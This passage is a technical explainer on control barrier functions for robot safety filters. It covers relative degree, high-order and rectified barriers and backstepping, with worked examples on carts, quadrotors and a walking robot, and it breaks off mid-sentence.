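If the filter stops at the second derivative, the robot can avoid the obstacle by braking but not by steering. That may be what the designer wants for a car that follows another and should slow down when it gets too close, but a car that may overtake also needs to steer. The third derivative brings in the steering, but also the rate of change of the driving force, which is not one of the robot's commands. Xiao and colleagues make that rate a new command and integrate it to recover the force. Ong and colleagues object that the original command then becomes a hidden part of the state, which makes it hard to keep the control effort small.

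A quadrotor's commands differ more in relative degree. The four propellers together produce a thrust along the body's axis, and differences between them produce torques that rotate the body. The thrust affects acceleration directly, so it appears in the second derivative of position. To accelerate sideways, though, a quadrotor has to tilt. A torque changes first the rate of rotation, then the tilt, then the velocity and finally the position, so it appears in the fourth derivative. The exception is the torque about the thrust axis, since spinning about that axis does not redirect the thrust. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, İdikut and colleagues, 2026) states that all three torques appear in the fourth derivative, but this one cancels in the paper's own formula.

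Liu and colleagues report that earlier quadrotor filters of this family worked only with acceleration commands and left a separate controller, which had no safety constraints, to tilt the vehicle. A large commanded acceleration could then require a tilt that this controller could not achieve, and the quadrotor might flip. The safety guarantee applied to a simplified vehicle that can accelerate instantly in any direction.

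*Control Barrier Function Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Dual Relative Degree* (Bahati, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) defines two numbers for such machines. The first is the derivative at which one group of commands appears. The second is the number of additional derivatives needed before the other group changes the effect of the first. In a quadrotor, for example, the torques change the direction of the thrust.

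### States at which the command drops out

Relative degree is defined at each state. It is uniform on a set if it is the same at every state in the set. The acceleration-commanded cart with h = d has a uniform relative degree of 2, because L_gL_f h is −1 everywhere.

Now place the cart between two walls, at x = −1 and x = 1, and combine both constraints in the single function h = 1 − x². With u as the acceleration in the positive x direction, the second derivative is

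ḧ = −2ẋ² − 2xu.

The coefficient of the command is −2x, which is zero halfway between the walls. Ong and colleagues describe such a function as having weak relative degree 2, meaning that the command appears in the second derivative at some states, and at all others its coefficient is zero in that derivative and every lower one. Barriers built on the second derivative can fail at the states where the coefficient is zero, a problem covered in a later section.

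Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, write that filter designs typically assume a uniform relative degree, and that engineers often fail to check this assumption. They call a filter inactive at a state if it lets every admissible command through. This can happen even when the command's coefficient is small but not zero, because a command within the motor's limits may be too weak to violate the condition. In their flight experiments, a quadrotor with a single barrier function left its safe set, and its commands chattered near the boundary.

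If a bounded safe set is defined by a single smooth function h, then h cannot have relative degree one everywhere in the set. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing Relative Degree Issues in Control Barrier Function Synthesis*. Because h is zero on the boundary and positive inside, it reaches a maximum in the interior, where its gradient is zero and so L_g h is zero. The robot is usually far from danger at that point, so an inactive filter may do no harm.

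A more troublesome case occurs on the boundary itself. Suppose a robot accepts separate velocity commands for east and north and must stay inside a circle of radius one metre. At the northernmost point, the barrier condition restricts the northward command but not the eastward one, which points along the edge. The relative degree there is formally one, because the definition requires only one command to have a nonzero coefficient. Yet if the robot moves east at 1 m/s for a tenth of a second, it ends up about 5 millimetres outside the circle.

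A quadrotor can have both problems at once. Thrust appears in the second derivative of its squared distance to an obstacle, with a coefficient that depends on the angle between the thrust and the line to the obstacle's centre. If the quadrotor is level and at the same height as the centre, the two are perpendicular and the coefficient is zero. Thrust then cannot slow the approach until torques have tilted the quadrotor.

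### Changing the model or the safety function

Relative degree depends on both the model and the safety function. The function h = d has relative degree 1 for the speed-commanded cart, 2 for the acceleration-commanded cart, and 3 if the model also includes motor lag. An engineer can lower the relative degree by choosing a simpler model, but the real cart still has inertia, so the safety guarantee then depends on how closely the cart follows the model.

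Changing the function can lower the relative degree without simplifying the model. For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues use the distance to the car ahead minus τ times the follower's speed, where τ is the minimum time gap between the cars. The corresponding function for the cart is h = d − τv, and its first derivative already contains the command:

ḣ = −v − τu.

With τ = 1 second and γ = 1 per second, the barrier condition becomes u ≤ d − 2v. Five metres from the wall at 3 m/s, the cart must now brake at 1 m/s² or more, but the filter based on h = d allowed full acceleration.

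The new safe set is smaller. One metre from the wall at 3 m/s, the cart is now outside it, although brakes capable of 4.5 m/s² could still prevent a collision. The set contains the states with v ≤ d/τ, which is the failed filter's condition v ≤ γd with γ = 1/τ. The old filter could only check this inequality, but a filter that uses it to define the safe set can choose commands that maintain it. Exponential and high-order barriers extend the same step to any relative degree.

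## How do exponential and high-order barriers bring the command back into the constraint?

The time-gap function d − τv works for the braking cart because a speed limit that tightens near the wall also keeps the cart from hitting it. Exponential and high-order barriers turn this idea into a general procedure. Both methods differentiate h until the command appears in the r-th derivative, then restrict that derivative so that h never falls below zero.

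The restriction cannot depend on h alone, because it would then ignore the speed that the cart has already built up. A filter that required ḧ ≥ −h, by analogy with the ordinary condition ḣ ≥ −h, would let the acceleration-commanded cart, for which ḧ = −u, accelerate towards the wall at up to d metres per second squared. If the cart starts at rest one metre away and always accelerates at this limit, its distance is d = cos t, and it hits the wall after 1.6 seconds at 1 m/s.

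### A chain of integrators

Quan Nguyen and Koushil Sreenath introduced the exponential control barrier function in 2016. Ames and colleagues trace it to two slightly earlier methods. One covered only position constraints of relative degree 2. The other worked in principle for any relative degree, but it relied on backstepping, which builds a controller one derivative at a time, and nobody had tried it beyond degree 2.

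The construction starts by collecting h and all its derivatives that do not contain the command:

η = (h, ḣ, …, h^(r−1)).

These depend only on the state, so the filter can compute them from the same measurement and model as before. The next derivative does contain the command. Call it μ:

μ = h^(r) = L_f^r h + (L_gL_f^(r−1) h)u.

If the coefficient of u is not zero and the motors are strong enough, an engineer can choose u to give μ any desired value. The engineer can therefore design as if μ were the command, then solve for u. The next section covers states where the coefficient is zero.

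This removes the robot's complicated dynamics from the design problem. Integrating μ gives h^(r−1), integrating that gives h^(r−2), and so on down to h. Every constraint of relative degree r leads to the same chain of r integrators, whether the robot is a cart or a walking machine. The chain is linear, so standard linear control methods apply.

The filter then imposes a linear lower bound on μ:

μ ≥ −(k₁h + k₂ḣ + … + k_r h^(r−1)).

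This constraint is still linear in u, so the quadratic program keeps its form, with L_gL_f^(r−1) h replacing L_g h. For r = 1, it is the ordinary condition ḣ ≥ −k₁h.

What remains is to choose the gains k₁, …, k_r. If a policy keeps pushing towards danger, the filter holds μ exactly at its bound, and h obeys the linear equation

h^(r) + k_r h^(r−1) + … + k₂ḣ + k₁h = 0.

Its solutions are built from exponentials e^(λt), where the possible values of λ, called poles, are the roots of λ^r + k_r λ^(r−1) + … + k₁. Choosing the poles first and computing the gains from them is called pole placement. Engineers normally use it to make a quantity settle at zero. Here h can stay at any positive value, but it must not cross zero.

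### Why the poles must be real and negative

Let the poles be −p₁, …, −p_r, where each p_i is a positive decay rate. The gains are then the coefficients of the product (λ + p₁)(λ + p₂)…(λ + p_r), so for r = 2 they are k₁ = p₁p₂ and k₂ = p₁ + p₂. The same factors define a sequence of functions:

ν₀ = h, ν_i = ν̇_(i−1) + p_i ν_(i−1) for i = 1, …, r.

Multiplying this out shows that ν_r is the left-hand side of the linear equation above. The filter's bound on μ is therefore the condition ν_r ≥ 0, or

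ν̇_(r−1) ≥ −p_r ν_(r−1).

This is an ordinary barrier condition with ν_(r−1) in place of h, so if ν_(r−1) starts at or above zero, it stays there. ν_(r−1) ≥ 0 is in turn a barrier condition for ν_(r−2), so ν_(r−2) also stays at or above zero if it starts there. Repeating the argument down the chain gives the same result for h.

Complex poles do not allow this factoring into real first-order steps, and they make h oscillate. For the cart, k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 2 put the poles at −1 ± 2i. This choice is stable by the usual standards of control engineering, because the distance settles to zero. But the distance overshoots zero as it settles, which a temperature controller could tolerate but which here means a collision. A cart that starts one metre away, moving toward the wall at 1 m/s, and keeps to the bound follows d = e^(−t) cos 2t, so it hits the wall after 0.79 seconds at 0.9 m/s.

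Oscillation also invalidates a comparison that Ames and colleagues use. They bound h(t) from below by the solution that keeps μ exactly at its limit, reasoning that any larger μ can only raise h. This is correct for real poles, because the effect of an extra push away from danger never changes sign. The effect can change sign if the poles are complex, so braking harder than necessary can leave h lower a little later than it would have been otherwise.

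The decay rates must be positive for the robot to be able to approach the boundary. With a rate of zero, ν_(i−1) could never decrease, and with a negative rate it would have to grow whenever it was positive.

The starting state restricts the rates further. The filter can enforce ν_r ≥ 0 because that function contains the command. The functions ν₁, …, ν_(r−1) do not, so they must already be at or above zero when the filter takes over. Where ν_(i−1) is positive at the start, this means

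p_i ≥ −ν̇_(i−1)/ν_(i−1) for i = 1, …, r − 1.

For the cart, the first of these conditions is p₁ ≥ v/d. A cart half a metre from the wall and moving at 2 m/s would arrive in a quarter of a second, so p₁ must be at least 4 per second.

Papers describe the same filter with different sign conventions. Ames and colleagues call p_i a root of the polynomial but also require p_i > 0, although the roots are then −p_i. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses p for the negative pole itself, so it writes ν̇ − pν. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) uses positive rates and negative roots, as this section does.

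### The cart learns to brake in time

For the acceleration-commanded cart, ν₀ = d and ν₁ = p₁d − v. Differentiating once more and adding p₂ν₁ gives

ν₂ = −u − (p₁ + p₂)v + p₁p₂d,

so the condition ν₂ ≥ 0 becomes

u ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v,

and the cart must start with v ≤ p₁d. The time-gap filter is a special case. With h = d − τv and α(h) = γh, it gives the same limit on u for p₁ = 1/τ and p₂ = γ.

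Suppose both rates are 2 per second and the cart approaches at 2 m/s. Five metres from the wall, it may accelerate at up to 12 m/s². At two metres the limit is zero, so it may hold its speed but not increase it. At one metre the limit is −4 m/s², so the cart must brake at 4 m/s² or more.

A cart whose policy commands constant speed never needs to brake that hard. The filter starts to act two metres from the wall, and t seconds later the distance is d = (2 + 2t)e^(−2t) metres. The braking increases smoothly to a peak of about 1.5 m/s² at half a second and then fades. At three seconds, the cart is 2 cm from the wall and almost at rest.

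The table shows how the rates change this approach at 2 m/s.

| Both rates | Acceleration limit at 5 m | Distance at which braking begins | Peak braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 1 m/s² | 4 m | 0.7 m/s² |
| 2 per second | 12 m/s² | 2 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 4 per second | 64 m/s² | 1 m | 2.9 m/s² |

Doubling the rates halves the braking distance and doubles the peak deceleration. Choi and colleagues describe high rates as less restrictive but more myopic. The choice depends mostly on how strong the brakes are, and a later section covers what happens when they are too weak.

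When the two rates differ, their order affects which starting states the theorem covers. It does not affect the limit on u, which depends only on their sum and product. With rates of 1 and 4 per second, the filter is u ≤ 4d − 5v in either order. The guarantee covers states with v ≤ d if the slower rate comes first, and v ≤ 4d if the faster one does. Choi and colleagues put the smallest rate last, which yields the larger set.

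The same recipe covers the cart with motor lag, whose actual acceleration a obeys ȧ = (u − a)/T. With all three rates at 2 per second, the condition becomes

u ≤ a + T(8d − 12v − 6a).

The initial state must satisfy v ≤ 2d and a ≤ 4d − 4v. The second inequality used to limit the command, but now limits the state because the cart can no longer change its acceleration instantly. The filter therefore has to act earlier. Suppose the cart is 2 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s with zero acceleration. Without lag, it could hold that speed for an instant. With a lag of T = 0.1 seconds, the filter already commands braking at 0.8 m/s².

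### Walking on stepping stones

A walking robot that must step on narrow footholds is a much harder test, because its dynamics involve dozens of variables. In *3D Dynamic Walking on Stepping Stones with Control Barrier Functions*, Nguyen, Hereid and colleagues (2016) tested exponential barriers on a model of DURUS, a humanoid that SRI International built for research on efficient walking. The model has 23 degrees of freedom. Motors drive 15 of them, two are passive springs at the ankles, and the other six describe the position and orientation of the body.

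The safety requirement applies only when the foot lands, but a barrier condition has to hold all the time. The two earlier circles solve this by constraining the whole swing, so that the foot can land only within the permitted range of step lengths. Two more circles do the same for step width.

For each circle's safety function h, the controller forms B = ḣ + βh and requires Ḃ + γB ≥ 0, so β and γ are the two decay rates. Its quadratic program also limits the motor torques and includes a condition that drives the robot towards its normal gait. The program may relax the gait condition, with a penalty, but not the barrier conditions. It may also vary γ over time, up to a fixed maximum, to find a solution within the torque limits. The safety guarantee still holds, because B cannot cross zero as long as γ stays bounded.

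In the simulations the robot walked at 0.6 m/s, and every step had a new random target with a tolerance of ±2.5 cm. The normal gait has steps 36.6 cm long and 23.3 cm wide. The controller handled targets from 22 to 50 cm when only the length varied, and from 12 to 33 cm when only the width varied. When both varied, the ranges shrank to 24 to 47 cm in length and 20 to 33 cm in width. The foot-placement constraints held throughout all three tests.

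Outside these ranges, the robot ended a step so far from its normal gait that the controller could not track the next one. The barriers constrain only the position of the foot, so balance depends on the relaxable gait condition. Each landing also changes the joint velocities abruptly, so B ≥ 0 must hold again at the start of every step. Nguyen and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation, not on the physical DURUS, and the stepping-stone result in the overview by Ames and colleagues is also from a simulation.

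### Replacing the constant rates

An exponential barrier fixes the shape of the speed limit. For the cart, the permitted speed is always proportional to the distance. Xiao and Belta removed this restriction in 2019 with the high-order control barrier function, which replaces each constant rate with a class K function:

ψ₀ = h, ψ_i = ψ̇_(i−1) + α_i(ψ_(i−1)) for i = 1, …, r.

The command first appears in ψ_r, and the filter enforces ψ_r ≥ 0. When α_i(s) = p_i s, ψ_i equals ν_i, so exponential barriers are high-order barriers with linear α_i. The high-order definition also allows h to depend on time, which suits moving obstacles.

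The proof works backward from the last function to the first. The filter ensures that ψ̇_(r−1) ≥ −α_r(ψ_(r−1)) at all times. If ψ_(r−1) starts at or above zero, it stays there by the comparison argument for ordinary barriers. By the definition of ψ_(r−1), this means that ψ̇_(r−2) ≥ −α_(r−1)(ψ_(r−2)), so the same argument applies to ψ_(r−2). After r rounds this gives h ≥ 0, provided that every function in the sequence starts at or above zero.

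Both 2019 versions of the paper omit the minus sign in front of α in the comparison lemma. The longer journal article, *High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao and Belta, 2022), restores it.

The class K functions also have to be smooth enough. The recursion differentiates α₁ a total of r − 1 times, α₂ one time fewer, and α_r not at all. For the cart, the general condition is

u ≤ α₂(α₁(d) − v) − α₁′(d)v,

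where α₁′ is the slope of α₁. Suppose both functions are squares, with coefficients of 1 in metres and seconds. The limit becomes (d² − v)² − 2dv, and the cart must start with v ≤ d². At 2 m/s, the limit is 509 m/s² five metres from the wall, compared with 12 for the linear filter with rates of 2 per second. At two metres it is −4 instead of zero. One metre from the wall, 2 m/s is already outside the permitted set.

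Xiao and Belta find the same pattern in general. Powers higher than one barely constrain the command while h is large, so the filter intervenes later but then tends to require a larger correction.

### Three shapes compared in a cruise-control simulation

To see how much the choice matters, Xiao and Belta simulated a 1,650 kg car with a target speed of 24 m/s behind a slower car travelling at a constant 13.89 m/s (50 km/h). The following car starts at 20 m/s with a gap of 100 metres, and the gap must never be less than 10 metres. The safety function is the gap minus 10 metres, so it starts at 90. The simulation recomputes the command every tenth of a second.

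Both class K functions, α₁ and α₂, were multiplied by a common gain p and tested in three forms. In the linear form both functions are linear, and in the quadratic form both are quadratic. The square-root form uses a square root for α₂ but keeps α₁ linear, which avoids differentiating a function whose slope is infinite at zero.

A first run used gains of 1 for the linear and square-root forms and 0.1 for the quadratic form. The square-root condition was active from the start, 90 metres before the limit, and with that gain the following car never reached its desired speed. The quadratic condition became active last but then required stronger braking. Xiao and Belta therefore raised the square-root gain to 2 and lowered the quadratic gain to 0.02 to keep the required braking within the car's limit of 0.4 times gravity. The table gives the remaining distance above the 10-metre minimum.

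| Form | Gain p | After 15 s | After 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 2 | 1.9 cm | 0.0003 mm |
| Linear | 1 | 4.1 cm | 0.4 mm |
| Quadratic | 0.02 | 15.7 m | 13.0 m |

The captions of the corresponding plots list a square-root gain of 1 instead of 2, but the numbers are more consistent with 2. h shrank by a factor of more than 60,000 in five seconds, and a gain of 1 would allow a factor of only about 150.

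The quadratic car stays far back because squaring a small number makes it smaller, so the permitted closing speed becomes tiny well before the gap closes. If the filter holds ψ₂ at zero, h eventually falls only like 1/(p√t). With p = 0.02 that is 50/√t, or roughly 11 metres after 20 seconds, which is close to the simulated value. By the same formula, the car would need about forty minutes to come within one metre of its limit.

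The comparison mixes the effects of gain and shape. By the same formula, a quadratic gain of 0.1 would leave about a fifth of the distance, so much of the 13 metres comes from the small gain and not from the quadratic shape alone. The experiment shows that filters with the same safety function and the same guarantee can behave very differently, but it does not rank the shapes, because each had a gain tuned for a different reason. The square-root results appear only in the preprint. In the published conference paper, Xiao and Belta compare only the linear and quadratic forms.

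### States that the guarantee leaves out

The proof needs every function in the sequence to start at or above zero. The forward invariant set is therefore the intersection of the sets ψ_i ≥ 0 for i = 0, …, r − 1, which can be much smaller than the original set h ≥ 0. Moon and colleagues stress that the filter does not make the original set invariant.

For the cart with rates of 2 per second, the intersection consists of the states with d ≥ 0 and v ≤ 2d. Like the time-gap set, it excludes a cart one metre from the wall at 3 m/s, although that cart could still stop. If the filter takes over in this state and the policy keeps pushing forward, the filter first commands braking at 8 m/s², which would be more than enough to stop the cart if it lasted. But the filter relaxes the braking as the cart slows, so the distance follows d = (1 − t)e^(−2t) and the cart touches the wall after one second at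 0.14 m/s.

A designer can often bring such a state into the set by choosing steeper functions. With p₁ = 3 per second, the cart would start exactly on the edge of the permitted set, and the filter would keep it safe. Xiao and Belta note that suitable functions always exist if h is positive at the start. The exceptions lie on the boundary, where h = 0. If ḣ < 0 there, the cart is moving into the wall, and ψ₁ is negative for every choice of α₁ because α₁(0) = 0. For a relative degree of 3 or more, there is a second exception, in which h and ḣ are both zero and ḧ is negative. An example is a cart with motor lag that stands against the wall while its motor is still pushing forward.

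Steeper class K functions delay the intervention, so they require stronger braking. Reducing their gains, which Xiao and Belta call penalties, lowers the braking required but shrinks the permitted set. A starting state may therefore need a gain too large for the motors, a conflict discussed below with motor limits.

Noise can also push a robot out of the set after a correct start. If the wall in the last example were only a painted line, the cart would overshoot it by 2.5 cm and then slowly return. *High-order Barrier Functions*, by Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas, proves this kind of recovery for its own version of the high-order barrier. This version makes the invariant set asymptotically stable, so states that start near the set stay near it and approach it over time. The proof does not assume that solutions exist forever. As the overshoot shows, h can still become negative on the way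 back.

### What the chain of integrators does not contain

The list η holds r numbers, but the robot's state may contain many more. The barrier condition does not include the other variables, which engineers call the internal state. Choi and colleagues show that a filter can keep h positive while driving these variables to infinity, even when the unfiltered controller would have kept them bounded.

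A cart that balances a pole illustrates the danger. If the pole tips towards the wall, the cart has to accelerate towards the wall to catch it. The filter blocks this acceleration when the cart is close to the wall, so the cart stops safely but the pole falls. The filter doesn't limit acceleration away from the wall, but that only tips the pole further.

Choi and colleagues derive conditions that reflect this one-sidedness. They treat the amount by which a command exceeds the barrier's minimum requirement as an input to the internal state, and the filter keeps this input nonnegative. Their main condition is that some such input can steer the internal state to an equilibrium while the robot is held at the edge of the constraint. Under further assumptions, such as large enough decay rates, the whole state then remains bounded. They recommend checking this before using a filter and stabilising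 the internal state while enforcing the barrier condition.

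## Where do these constructions fail, and what can replace them?

Exponential and high-order barriers can fail at states where the command's coefficient in the r-th derivative of h is zero. Many natural safety functions have such states, often where the robot is in no danger.

### A cart between two walls

Ong and colleagues demonstrate the failure with the cart between walls at x = −1 and x = 1, whose safety function is h = 1 − x² and whose command u is its acceleration to the right. If both class K functions are the identity, the high-order recursion gives

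ψ₁ = −2xẋ + 1 − x²,

and the filter's condition, ψ̇₁ + ψ₁ ≥ 0, becomes

−2xu ≥ 2ẋ² + 4xẋ − 1 + x².

At the centre, the left side is zero, which leaves 2ẋ² ≤ 1. If the cart crosses the centre faster than about 0.71 m/s, no command satisfies the condition. Close to the centre, a suitable command exists, but it can be very large. One centimetre to the right of the centre, a cart moving right at 1 m/s has to brake at 52 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity.

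On the way to the centre, the filter instead speeds the cart up. Suppose the cart coasts to the right at 1 m/s and the policy requests no acceleration. The filter starts pushing the cart forward 27 cm before the centre. The cart reaches 1.3 m/s at 10 cm from the centre and 5 m/s at 2 cm. In the equations, its speed becomes infinite at the centre, 0.2 seconds after the filter first intervened, and the solution ends there. This does not violate the safety theorem, because h stays positive for as long as the solution exists.

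This happens because h peaks at the centre. Since ḣ = −2xẋ, ḣ must fall to zero as the cart reaches the centre at any finite speed. The high-order condition limits how fast ḣ may fall, and near the centre the cart can slow that fall only by speeding up.

Nothing threatens the cart at this point. From the centre at 1 m/s, steady braking at 0.5 m/s² would stop it before the wall. The danger is an artefact of describing two walls with one smooth function. With a separate function for each wall, 1 − x and 1 + x, the command's coefficient is never zero, and the same rates give

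−(1 + x) − 2ẋ ≤ u ≤ (1 − x) − 2ẋ.

This range is always 2 m/s² wide, so a command always exists. Some regions are harder to split. Tan and colleagues consider a robot that has to stay inside a circle, with the squared radius minus the squared distance from the centre as its safety function. The coefficient is zero at the centre, and no finite number of straight walls reproduces the circle exactly.

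Other class K functions do not fix the problem. At x = 0, ψ₁ equals α₁(1) whatever the speed, so the set that the filter should keep invariant contains the centre at every speed. The condition there is 2ẋ² ≤ α₂(α₁(1)), which fails above a critical speed because the right side is fixed. Doubling both rates only raises that speed from 0.71 to 1.41 m/s.

Ong and colleagues found the same failure in a simulated aircraft with a symmetric limit on its pitch angle. The aircraft's command passes through a lagging actuator, and the command's coefficient is zero at zero pitch. As the pitch returned towards zero, the high-order filter's command diverged towards minus infinity, and after about 10.9 seconds the simulation had no valid solution.

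### Several functions instead of one

Even when a high-order barrier works, it differs from an ordinary barrier, which describes its safe set with a single function. The high-order guarantee applies to the intersection of the sets ψ_i ≥ 0, and in general neither h nor ψ_(r−1) alone describes that intersection. For the cart in front of one wall with rates of 2 per second, ψ₁ = 2d − v. If the wall is only a painted line, ψ₁ is positive for a cart that is one metre past the line and reversing toward it at 3 m/s, even though h is negative there.

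Results about stability and robustness therefore do not carry over automatically. Xu and colleagues' proof of attraction, for example, uses −h as a single measure of distance from the set, but an intersection of several sets has no such ready-made measure. For their high-order version, Tan and colleagues had to compare the whole list ψ₀, …, ψ_(r−1) with a chain of scalar equations. To handle lasting disturbances, they also assume that the disturbance does not appear in a lower derivative of h than the command does. Wheel slip that shifts the cart's position directly would break this assumption, because it appears in ḣ, whereas the command first appears in ḧ.

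### Flattening the function where the command has no effect

Tan and colleagues repair the high-order barrier by making the safety function constant around the troublesome states. Let b be the original function, such as 1 − x². The designer picks a number ξ > 0 such that b ≥ ξ wherever the command's coefficient vanishes, and then uses

h = χ(b/ξ).

The function χ is zero at zero, increases until its argument reaches 1, and equals 1 from there on. It must also be r times differentiable. In their simulation, Tan and colleagues use χ(τ) = 1 + (τ − 1)³ up to τ = 1.

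On the resulting plateau, all derivatives of h are zero, so the filter's condition only requires a positive number to be nonnegative, which is true for every command. Off the plateau, the command's coefficient is nonzero, so a strong enough command can satisfy the condition. The original constraint is unchanged because h and b are zero at the same states.

With the plateau, designers also know in advance where the filter will leave the policy's commands unchanged. Tan and colleagues recommend this property for training learned controllers and for precise manoeuvres such as spacecraft docking. They tested it on a simulated rigid body that had to turn while keeping its orientation within a chain of permitted regions. For five seconds, an extra signal pushed the body towards leaving them. The filter kept it inside and changed commands only while b was below the chosen ξ of 0.6.

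The repair assumes that the states where the control input has a zero coefficient lie strictly inside the constraint set. This assumption fails for the level quadrotor at the height of an obstacle's centre, because the coefficient of its thrust is zero at any distance from the obstacle, including at the obstacle's surface.

The proof also assumes unlimited commands, which matters for the cart between two walls. With ξ = 0.5, the plateau extends 71 cm to either side of the centre. If the cart is coasting at 1 m/s, the filter does nothing until the cart leaves the plateau. With the cubic χ and identity class K functions, it then cuts the cart's speed to 0.46 m/s within 0.05 s. This takes an average deceleration of about 11 m/s², although steady braking at less than 2 m/s² would have prevented a collision.

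Lanza, Köhler and colleagues (2026), in *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems*, use almost the same cart example and conclude that no high-order barrier can keep the cart between the walls. They reason that any smooth function of position that is positive between the walls and not outside them must be flat at some point between the walls. This is correct, but it rules out only barriers with a uniform relative degree, a property they treat as a prerequisite. Tan and colleagues' function is flat over a whole interval and still keeps the cart inside.

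### Rectified barriers

Ong and colleagues propose a different remedy, the rectified control barrier function, which uses the derivative of h only when the robot is approaching the boundary too fast. For relative degree 2, let ψ₁ = ḣ + α(h) as before. The new function is

h_R = h − max(0, −γ(ψ₁)),

where γ is an extended class K function whose slope is zero only at zero, so that the two pieces join smoothly. With the choice γ(s) = s|s|, the function h_R equals h where ψ₁ ≥ 0 and h − ψ₁² elsewhere.

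Where ψ₁ ≥ 0, the robot's motion already satisfies the ordinary barrier condition, and the filter leaves the command unchanged. Where ψ₁ < 0, the penalty contains ḣ, so the command appears in the first derivative of h_R. This makes h_R a single ordinary barrier function, and the standard stability and robustness results apply under their usual assumptions.

The construction requires that ḣ ≥ −α(h) wherever the command's coefficient in ḧ is zero. The cart between two walls meets this requirement because ḣ = 0 at the centre. When the cart coasts at 1 m/s, the rectified filter lets it cross the centre and does not act until 41 cm past it. In the aircraft simulation, the rectified filter also let the pitch pass through zero and kept it within its limits.

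Rectification can also enlarge the safe set. For the cart in front of one wall with α(h) = 2h, the high-order set requires v ≤ 2d, while the rectified set requires only v ≤ 2d + √d, with d in metres and v in metres per second. A cart one metre from the wall and moving toward it at 3 m/s is outside the high-order set but on the boundary of the rectified set. To stay in the rectified set, it must initially brake at 7.5 m/s².

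Joseph Breeden and Dimitra Panagou earlier proposed a similar function that subtracts ½ḣ² whenever ḣ is negative. In the cart example, its safe set is almost the same as the rectified one. But Ong and colleagues show that its barrier condition can fail outside that set, so a cart pushed out by a disturbance may not return.

The main weakness of the basic rectified barrier is chatter. For the cart in front of the wall, the filter doesn't limit the command while v ≤ 2d. As soon as v exceeds 2d, the limit becomes roughly −2v − ½, which at 2 m/s means braking at 4.5 m/s². The braking brings the speed back below 2d, the filter stops limiting the command, and the cycle repeats.

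Ong and colleagues smooth this transition by replacing ψ₁ with ψ₁ − ε, so the penalty begins slightly earlier. With ε = 0.1 m/s, the limit changes continuously but still steeply. At about 2 m/s, it falls from +0.5 to −3.6 m/s² while the speed rises by 4 cm/s. A larger ε makes the change gentler, but if ε is too large, the requirement fails at the states where the coefficient is zero. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning can produce very large commands.

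For higher relative degrees, the construction repeats the same step at each derivative. A version for two derivatives also handles commands that first appear in different derivatives. A wheeled robot could use a command from the second derivative when those in the first are not enough to keep it safe, provided that the two sets of coefficients are linearly independent wherever they are nonzero. Xiao and colleagues' method for such robots turned one command into a hidden state, but this version does not. Extending it to relative degrees above 2 remains future work.

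### Backstepping through a virtual controller

Backstepping starts from the easier problem in which the controller can set the velocity directly. Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions*, design a virtual controller k₀ that would keep this simplified robot safe. The actual velocity v can differ from k₀, so they subtract a penalty for the difference:

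h_B = h − ‖v − k₀‖²/(2μ), with μ > 0.

The penalty is never negative, so h_B ≥ 0 implies h ≥ 0. The command changes v and therefore appears in ḣ_B, with a coefficient that vanishes only where v = k₀. There, the robot is already moving as the virtual controller would, and the barrier condition holds for any command.

For the cart in front of a wall, the simplest virtual controller stands still. With k₀ = 0 the new function is

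h_B = d − v²/(2μ).

For a cart approaching the wall, the barrier function is nonnegative exactly when steady braking at μ would stop the cart before it hits. But because the function penalizes the square of the velocity, it treats motion away from the wall the same way. With μ = 4.5 m/s², the function is negative for a cart one metre from the wall that is retreating faster than 3 m/s.

Other virtual controllers exclude even more states that are harmless. If k₀ = 2d, the set contains only states in which the cart's speed is close to 2d, so it excludes a cart standing still three metres from the wall.

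The method needs a system in strict-feedback form, where the velocity acts on the position and the command can push the velocity in every direction. The virtual controller must also have two continuous derivatives, which rules out the usual quadratic program because its output has a kink where the constraint becomes active. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (Gacsi, Cohen and Molnar, 2025) describes a smooth substitute. It replaces max(0, s) in the one-line filter formula with (s + √(s² + σ))/2, where a small σ > 0 smooths the kink. The correction is then always slightly larger than necessary.

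For longer chains, backstepping requires one virtual controller per level, and the designer has to differentiate each one to build the next. But it produces an ordinary barrier with well-behaved commands, and it can handle commands that enter at different levels.

Gacsi and colleagues reduce the excess caution by combining backstepping with rectification. They compare the actual value of ḣ with the value that it would have under the virtual controller:

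s = ḣ(v) − ḣ(k₀).

If s ≥ 0, the robot is moving at least as safely as the virtual controller would, and the new function equals h. Otherwise, it equals h minus a penalty such as s²/(2μ). For the cart, the new function no longer penalizes backing away quickly or standing still.

The virtual controller k₀ must satisfy its own barrier condition with some margin. This margin prevents chatter without a separate ε, but the designer still has to construct k₀. In a pendulum simulation, the activated version had a larger safe set than plain backstepping but needed slightly larger, sharper commands. The high-order filter in the same simulation had no feasible command from some starting states.

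### Filtering a speed command

Many robots already have a controller that follows velocity commands. Engineers can filter the velocity command and let that controller track it, instead of building a barrier for the forces and torques. The filter then uses a reduced-order model. For the cart, this is the speed-commanded version, which has relative degree 1.

This arrangement suits learned policies because many of them output velocities and the engineer may have no access to the motor torques. The tracking controller below the filter can itself be a neural network, such as a learned walking policy. Poor tracking can cause a collision, whereas a poor navigation policy above the filter only wastes time.

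Suppose the filtered speed command is v_s = γd and the cart's actual speed follows it with a lag T, so that v̇ = (v_s − v)/T. The distance then obeys

T d̈ + ḋ + γd = 0.

If 4γT > 1, the solution oscillates and the cart reaches the wall. With γ = 1 per second and a lag T of half a second, a cart that starts two metres away at 2 m/s follows d = 2e^(−t) cos t. It hits the wall after 1.6 seconds at 0.4 m/s, although every command the filter issued was safe for the simplified cart. If T is a quarter of a second or less, the cart does not reach the wall.

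Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, give a general condition. They measure the tracking error with a function V that is at least β times the squared velocity error, and assume that the tracking controller reduces V at a rate of at least λ. With α(h) = αh, they also tighten the barrier condition on the speed command by a margin ‖∇h‖²/σ, where a smaller σ is more cautious. The set h ≥ V/c is then forward invariant for the full robot if

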